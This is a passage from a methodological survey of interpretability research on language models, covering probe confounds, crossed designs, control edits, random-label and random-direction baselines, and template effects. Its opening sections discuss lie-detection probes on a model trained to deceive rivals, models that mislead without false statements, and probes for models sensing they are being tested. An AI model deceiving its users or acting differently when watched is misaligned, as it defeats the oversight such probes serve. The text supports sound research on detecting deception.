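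A similar problem arises with probes for lies, because a model usually tells the truth when it does what it is supposed to do. *The Truth Was Never Gone* separates the two with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user is either an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so neither letter is tied to truth.

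In trials with allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on these trials could be detecting either. In trials with rivals they are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for the two always add up to 1.

The main experiment used a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to give every rival a false answer. Its last-layer hidden states still contained the true value on rival trials, since a probe trained on both ally and rival trials reached an AUC of 1.000 on them. A truth probe trained only on ally trials averaged 0.006 on the same states, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

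The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to separating the labels alone. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, and a probe could read the value only in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but that model deceived rivals much less reliably.

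A probe can still learn the right property despite aliasing. In two other models, truth probes trained only on allies reached 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. But we can't tell from the training data which property a probe will learn. In one comparison, two probes were both perfect on allies, yet one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival trials.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses from three models and 15 such personas. For each question, the model gave one answer as itself and one in character. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This is a choice of definition, since a model that plays a flat-earther on request may not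 be trying to deceive anyone.

In this dataset, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed the true answers after the persona's system prompt, so that true and false answers had the same prompt. In a separate test, they paired correct answers that broke an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. For the instruction to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, for example, they compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

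| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple statements, with and without "not" | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
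| The same statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes were trained on data in which the system prompt varied with honesty, and their performance fell below chance once the prompt was the same for both answers. The fourth was trained on pairs with identical prompts, and its performance hardly changed. It still failed the compliance test because its training data did not separate truth from obedience.

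The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. They added yes-or-no questions with a system prompt instructing the model to give the wrong answer, which makes the false answer both compliant and likely. The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising because they designed the training data for that test. The persona results are better evidence because the training data contained no such personas. The probe scored at least 0.900 on them in all three models.

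Compliance is probably not the only confound. The researchers ran two more tests, one where the false answer was more likely and one where it matched a character's private belief. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly, but its AUC was only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt, so something the tests didn't cover must have misled it. Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably mislead without saying anything false, so a study of deception also has to vary the intent to mislead independently of whether the statement is true.

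### Swapping roles to rule out elimination

Sometimes the confound is another way of working out the answer. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a model's hidden states contain information about a path it did not choose. Gemma-4-31B-it read the rules of a small maze and chose between A and B, and Sion then used a probe to try to identify a later step on the other path. In an early version of the experiment, only two places could be that step, and one of them was on the chosen path, so identifying that one was enough to find the other by elimination. A control that used this method was right on both versions of a maze in 81.8% of cases, compared with 68.8% for the probe.

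Sion then gave the unchosen path two continuations, one leading to a reward and one to a dead end. In a paired maze, the two continuations swapped roles, while the best choice and the set of place names stayed the same. In two earlier versions, how often each name occurred had revealed the answer, so Sion lengthened the dead ends until the counts matched.

The probe compared the model's state just before its answer with the hidden states at the place names. In the strictest version, the names came before the first difference between the two prompts, so their hidden states were identical in both mazes. Any probe that used only the names and the choice would therefore give the same answer for both mazes and be wrong on one, so its accuracy could not exceed 50%. The actual probe reached 52.1%, which was not significantly above that limit.

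Two positive controls show that the method could detect comparable information. The same kind of probe identified a place on the chosen path from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, and the correct continuation of that path from two candidates 75.6% of the time. Sion treats the study as exploratory and does not conclude that the model never represents the other path. When the differing rules came before the place names, the probe reached 70.3%, but the hidden states at the names could then also differ between the mazes.

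### When the missing combination is unnatural

A common objection to crossed designs is that some combinations hardly ever occur in real life. People rarely phrase a personal request as a multiple-choice question, and a committed flat-earther doesn't say that the Earth is round. A model may react to the oddness of such inputs, so the crossed design could replace one confound with another.

The linear model shows when this is a problem. Suppose the two mixed combinations are equally odd and oddness adds a vector u to both. The effect of context, averaged over the two formats, is

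½[h(1, 1) − h(0, 1)] + ½[h(1, 0) − h(0, 0)] = ½(c − u) + ½(c + u) = c

Test prompts in free text and user requests in exam format are both unusual. If they are equally unusual, this oddness cancels out when the difference between test prompts and user requests is averaged over the two formats. If the test prompt in free text is odd by u₁ and the user request in exam format by u₂, an error of (u₁ − u₂)/2 remains. Researchers therefore need both mixed combinations, and the two should be about equally unusual. Researchers can partly check this by measuring the probability the model assigns to each text.

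The persona test with a shared prompt includes only one of the two odd combinations, a true answer from a flat-earther. A false answer from a flat-earther is not odd, so truth and oddness coincide in that comparison. Adding false answers from the ordinary assistant would supply the other odd combination. Oddness probably doesn't explain the new probe's performance, because its training included both likely and unlikely true answers, and it did equally well when the true and false answers each came naturally from their own prompts.

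Unusual combinations may also occur naturally. Nguyen and colleagues observed that some real users send chatbots math problems that look like benchmark questions. Selecting such examples from a large collection avoids rewriting, though they may be few and cover only some topics. If a probe gives similar results on natural and constructed examples, the oddness of the constructed ones is less of a concern.

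Some properties cannot be separated from all of their signs. Removing the loudness from angry speech, for example, may remove some of the anger, and a model cannot recognize a test from a prompt that contains no sign of one. A researcher can still cross the individual signs with each other to find out which ones the model responds to.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that a prompt completely determines the hidden state at its end. The same text therefore can't produce one hidden state when a model is about to lie and another when the same model is about to be honest. To vary behavior while holding the text fixed, researchers have to measure the hidden state after the model has begun its answer, or intervene during generation.

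## Comparison conditions and what a difference shows

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different hidden states. Changing "he" to "she" in a prompt will therefore almost surely change the hidden state at the end, but so will replacing "big" with "large". To connect the difference to gender, a researcher needs to know how much other edits change the hidden state.

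A *control edit* is a change of similar size that leaves the variable of interest alone. Let d(x, x′) measure how much a hidden state or an output changes when x′ replaces x. The *excess effect* is

excess = mean d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − mean d(xᵢ, xᵢ″)

where xᵢ′ is prompt i with the edit of interest and xᵢ″ is the same prompt with a control edit. If changing the pronoun moves the hidden state by 0.12 on average and control edits move it by 0.10, the excess effect is only 0.02.

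### Swapping a patient's gender

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used control edits to reexamine a common test for bias. They took 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosing a patient, leaving out those where gender matters medically, and swapped all the gendered words. As a control, they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. The difference of 0.8 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), although the 14.9% would have looked like strong sensitivity to gender without the control.

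A larger model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after paraphrasing. The difference was significant (p = 0.038), so gender probably had a small effect in that model. In both models, however, paraphrasing alone could account for most of the changes that a simple before-and-after test would attribute to gender.

The size of a control edit affects how often a model's answers change. In a test with questions about whether patients could manage at home, answers changed in 6% of cases when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched each paraphrase to the share of tokens that the edit of interest changed. Without matching, the effect of changing more text can be mistaken for an effect specific to that edit. Adding expressive words such as "really" to the patient descriptions changed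 a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers 10 percentage points more often than adding one irrelevant sentence did, but only 2 points more often than matched paraphrases did.

They also checked that the comparison could detect a real effect. Swapping the patient's gender should change the answer to "Is this patient male?" For the smaller Llama model, it did in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after paraphrasing. Making the patient a year older should not affect that answer, and four of five measures showed no effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The fifth showed a barely significant one (p = 0.046).

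With these controls, Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice. Only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant, all for expressive language in the smaller model. The other effects may still exist, since the study had just 100 patient descriptions. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too high and real effects harder to detect.

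Comparing only the size of changes can also miss a bias. Suppose a gender swap changes ten recommendations out of 100, all from treatment to no treatment, while paraphrasing changes five in each direction. Both edits change 10% of the answers, but only the gender swap consistently disadvantages one group. Yang and colleagues found a milder case in biographies of professors and nurses. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would choose "professor" by about 0.5, yet the model's answers changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after paraphrasing. For hidden states, researchers can look for a consistent direction by averaging the difference vectors instead of their lengths.

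Edits of equal size at the input can have very different effects later. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Merin replaced a digit with one of ten random words, or added one of ten random noise vectors to its embedding. The ten words were about as far apart at the input as the ten noisy embeddings. At the last token of the prompt, an ordinary probe identified the word in 24% to 74% of cases, depending on the layer, but the noise vector in only 11% to 15%. Guessing would give 10%. Noise is therefore too weak a control for replacing a word, even when its size matches.

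### Baselines for probes

A probe needs a baseline too, because it may learn a task from its training examples even if the hidden states contain nothing specific to that task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels. Their main example was predicting parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to memorize each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

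| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at predicting parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 units is almost as good at memorizing arbitrary tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

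*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its method scored 74% on a control task with random labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Because the random tag depends on the word, and hidden states contain a lot of information about the word, a high control score can come partly from the representation.

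Random labels used as a control should preserve any shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any link between the labels and individual states. Probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, with an average AUC advantage of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

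An untrained network provides another baseline. Rozner and Shain (2026) point out in *Perturbation* that distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace to have a chosen causal effect, can find such subspaces even in networks with random weights. Their method fine-tunes a model on a single altered example and measures which other examples change with it. It separated the two uses of "-er" in words like "teacher" and "taller" with an AUC of 0.89 in a trained RoBERTa model and close to chance (0.52) in an untrained one.

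### Baselines for directions

Researchers often test a direction in a model's hidden states by adding it during a run (*steering*) or by removing it. Adding any large enough vector will disturb the model, so they compare the result with that of a random direction of the same length. They make the random direction by drawing every entry from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector. In d dimensions, its cosine with any fixed direction typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, or 0.02 for d = 2,500. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the same spread in Qwen3-4B. Adding the paper's random direction had no clear systematic effect on how often the model declined to answer.

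A random direction can also affect a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the study's measure of social events in generated stories by 6.6 percentage points. The learned direction had a much larger effect, raising the measure by 23.7 points relative to the random direction when added and lowering it by 17.8 when subtracted. Testing one random direction doesn't show how much the effects of random directions vary, so it is better to test many.

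A control that doesn't affect the model would also be uninformative. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checked for this when removing a learned direction linked to an unwanted behavior. The behavior occurred in 21 of 50 responses without any intervention, 19 with a random direction removed and 9 with the learned direction removed. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 responses, so it did affect the model, though it had little effect on how often the behavior occurred.

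Hidden states usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction may mostly miss the important ones. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) therefore used two stricter controls in addition to random directions of equal length. One was a direction computed in the usual way but from shuffled labels. The other was a direction that changed the model's output on unrelated text as much as the learned direction did. The learned directions clearly outperformed all three.

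### Present, computed or used

A difference that exceeds its baseline can support three separate claims. A value is *present* in a hidden state if the state changes with it in a consistent way. It was *computed* if the model worked it out from the input instead of only carrying copies of the numbers or words that determine it. It is *used* at a position if changing it there changes the output.

Merin's arithmetic problems show why we need separate tests for whether a model represents a value and whether it uses that value. In one problem, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The model answers 47 without writing the intermediate sum of 60. A hidden state could contain copies of both thirties without their sum. It could also contain the sum even if the model computed its answer without using it.

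Merin used the families of ten prompts that differ in one digit to test whether the hidden state contains that digit. A probe that compared each prompt with its family's average identified the digit far better than an ordinary probe did. The ordinary probe fails because the digit's effect is small compared with the differences between questions. In Ouro-1.4B, one of the four models, the spread among the ten versions of a question was only 5% to 7% of the spread between questions. When Merin added an irrelevant sentence about park benches and varied their color, the family-average probe also identified the color almost perfectly at the last token. If the hidden state contains traces of every input, a probe that seems to read a value the model computed may be computing that value itself from the inputs.

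### Testing whether a value was computed

Merin's test for computation starts with a *copy ceiling*, the accuracy a linear probe reaches from only the input digits, each given as a one-hot vector. This probe can add up a separate contribution from each digit, but it can't represent how the digits interact. If a probe on the hidden states does better than the ceiling, the model must have combined the digits somehow.

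A network can combine two digits without adding them. In simple additions such as "What is A plus B?", the probe exceeded the copy ceiling by 0.37 for a + b and by 0.46 for a − b, although the problem doesn't require a − b. A general mixture of the two digits could make both the sum and the difference readable.

The next step therefore changes the operation. Merin wrote pairs of problems that were identical except that a friend either "gave her" or "took" some stickers. If the model computes the intermediate value, its hidden states should favor a + b in the first version and a − b in the second. After removing the copies and the answer from Ouro-1.4B's hidden states, Merin measured how much of the remaining variance each value explained:

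| Problem | Explained by a + b | Explained by a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Adds b | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Subtracts b | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The correct value leads by 0.002 in the first row and 0.007 in the second, for an average lead of 0.0045. A general preference for sums or differences would raise one lead and lower the other, so it cancels out in the average. The correct values explain 0.007 on average, and the average lead is about 0.63 of that.

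Merin created 420 sets of artificial hidden states to decide what ratio was high enough. These sets contained copies and general mixtures of the inputs but no computed intermediate value. Their highest ratio was 0.19, and Merin set the threshold at 0.30. Ouro-1.4B passed, although the signal makes up less than 1% of the remaining variance.

An earlier version of this test compared probe accuracies instead of explained variance, and it failed its positive control, a case where the answer is known to be yes. Qwen2.5-7B was one token away from writing an intermediate value, so it must already have computed it, but the test scored 0.017, well below its threshold. At that position, probes could read even random functions of the two digits with 99% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy for the sum and the difference was therefore near its maximum in both versions of the problem and couldn't show which one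 the model favored. Without the positive control, a researcher could have taken the low score as evidence that the model had computed nothing.

Merin fixed the details of the new test before trying it on fresh controls. The test detected the computed value in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and gave no false positives on 420 new sets of artificial states. However, Mistral-7B replaced a smaller Qwen model that had narrowly missed the required accuracy on the task. In small networks trained from scratch, the test was also positive at positions where the value was readable but the network did not use it, so a positive result is not evidence that a network uses the value.

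### Testing whether a value is used

To test whether the model uses a value encoded in one prompt's hidden state, Merin replaced the content of the directions that encode it with the content from a partner prompt. Merin calls this a *clamp*. If the model uses the value in those directions, its output should change to match the partner's value. Merin also replaced the whole hidden state as a positive control and a random subspace as a negative control.

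The copies have to be removed from the clamped directions first. In one experiment, clamping changed the value the model wrote in 30% of pairs when the copies were included and in 2% when they were removed, so most of the apparent effect of the computed value had come from a copied digit.

Merin checked the clamp on two arithmetic cases and on prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To complete the city prompts, Qwen2.5-7B has to identify the country without writing it. The table shows how often each replacement changed the output as predicted.

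| Value and position | Clamp | Random subspace | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate number, just before the model writes it | 61% | 0% | 95% |
| Intermediate number, four tokens before the model needs it | 81% | 0% | 89% |
| Country, at the city's name | 79% | 0% | 85% |
| Country, at the end of the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that information can be present at a position without the model using it there. From layer 12 on, a simple classifier could read the country from the hidden state at the end of the prompt with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00. But replacing that entire hidden state had no effect through layer 20, so the model wasn't using that copy of the country. The classifier alone could not have distinguished this position from the city's name, where the model did use the country.

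The question remains open for the sticker problems. Clamping the intermediate value in Ouro-1.4B changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random subspace and 91% for the directions that encode the answer. The effect is smaller than the 10-point difference Merin required. The problems also have the form a + b − c, so the last digit of a + b is always the last digit of the answer plus c. No probe can therefore distinguish a model that added first from one that formed the answer and mixed it with a copy of c.

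Merin also retested a claim by Kudo and colleagues that models work out intermediate answers only while writing their reasoning. When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, a probe at the end of the prompt read the intermediate answer with up to 0.58 accuracy, which seems to contradict the claim. Merin then replaced the hidden states at all five positions between the equation for that value and the token before the final answer with those from a partner prompt. In pairs with the same final answer, only 0.2% to 0.3% of replacements had the effect expected if the model were carrying the intermediate answer, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced one of the original numbers. The model therefore didn't seem to carry the intermediate answer forward on its own. In pairs with different final answers, the replacement produced the partner's answer 8% of the time, so the model may have carried some information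 about the final answer. When the model wrote its reasoning, the tests were inconclusive.

### Prompts from one template are not independent

The same probe can give different results on different kinds of prompts. On questions like "What is 247 plus 580?", Merin's ordinary probe read both numbers at the last token with accuracies of 0.96 to 1.00. On varied word problems, it rarely did much better than guessing. The additions all had the same wording, so little else varied that could obscure the digits. Testing thousands of additions alone would have given a precise result that didn't apply to word problems.

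Prompts from the same template share wording, length and grammar, so their results tend to be alike. Suppose there are n prompts, with m from each template, and any two results from the same template have a correlation of r. If a single result has variance σ², the variance of the average is

(σ² / n)(1 + (m − 1)r)

Independent results would give σ²/n. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision, is therefore

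n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If results for prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 prompts from five templates give about as much information as 16 independent prompts. The table shows why adding more prompts from the same templates provides little more information.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
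| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 17 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |

Treating the 1,000 prompts from five templates as independent would make the standard error almost eight times too small. Minimal pairs reduce the problem because subtracting one prompt's result from the other's removes what the two prompts share. They don't eliminate it, because the effect of an edit can also differ between templates.

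Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark criticized studies of language for treating the words they tested as if they were the only words of interest. To draw conclusions about language in general, researchers should treat stimuli as a *random factor*, a sample from a larger population, just as they do with participants. A simple way to do this is to average the results within each template and analyze those averages, so that five templates give only five data points.

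### When a probe direction depends on its prompt

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* applies this argument to evaluation awareness. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness by taking the average hidden state for prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average for prompts that suggest ordinary use. They then score a model by how well the resulting direction separates other test prompts from ordinary ones. The paper kept the task text the same and varied only the wording around it, pairing each of six ways to announce a test with each of six ways to suggest ordinary use, for 36 combinations.

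Two directions built with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wording, the similarity was 0.37. The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within this range.

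Correlations based on four models are unstable, and random scores would often produce both positive and negative correlations too. But when the paper split the scoring prompts in half, each wording gave similar trends in both halves. After a correction for the smaller samples, the trends had a reliability of 0.87, so the differences between wordings weren't just noise.

The paper also calculated how reliably the scores distinguish between models, using

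reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here k is the number of wordings and n is the number of sets of tasks. The variance σ²_m comes from consistent differences between models. The terms σ²_mw and σ²_mi measure how much those differences change with the wording and with the tasks, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. With one wording and one set of tasks, the reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Consistent differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance in scores.

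These figures come from four models in one family. In two other families, the trend also changed sign with the wording, but the reliability of a single wording ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across all three families. The near-perfect agreement between tasks also depends on the design, because placing the same task in both kinds of prompt cancels most of its effect. A single task gave almost the same direction as the full set, with a cosine of 0.99, while a single item gave a cosine of only 0.14 in prompts from one of the earlier studies, which varied more. The results show that this way of measuring evaluation awareness is unreliable, but not that models fail to represent being tested.

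If models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine wordings would be enough to rank them with a reliability of 0.80. The paper recommends reporting the score for each wording, since an average would hide how much the scores vary.

### Preregistration and held-out templates

A researcher who tries many wordings and then picks one could report almost any trend. *Preregistration* limits this freedom by requiring the researcher to record the stimuli, the analysis and the criterion for a positive result before seeing the results.

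Merin preregistered most of the studies, so readers can see when the rules for passing changed. In the first study of sticker problems, the probe had to read a + b better than every alternative by at least 0.15. The margin was 0.118, so Merin recorded the result as unclear. A second study with new templates had a margin of 0.075. Merin reports both thresholds, and this result passed the 0.025 set after the first study but would have failed the original 0.15.

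Held-out prompts should also come from templates that were not used in training, so Merin kept all prompts from the same template together when dividing the data.

The same applies to other choices, such as the layer and strength of an intervention. Raj chose these on one set of data and tested them unchanged on another. The effects on behavior carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But with a limit of one percentage point on the accuracy lost in general tests, only 37.5% of the chosen interventions both changed behavior and stayed within the limit on the new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

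Preregistration can't make a flawed test valid. Merin's first operation test had a clear decision rule, but only the positive control revealed that the test didn't work. If the same person wrote all the templates, a probe may learn habits of wording that the held-out templates share. Templates by other authors, or prompts from real users, are a stricter test of whether a result generalizes.
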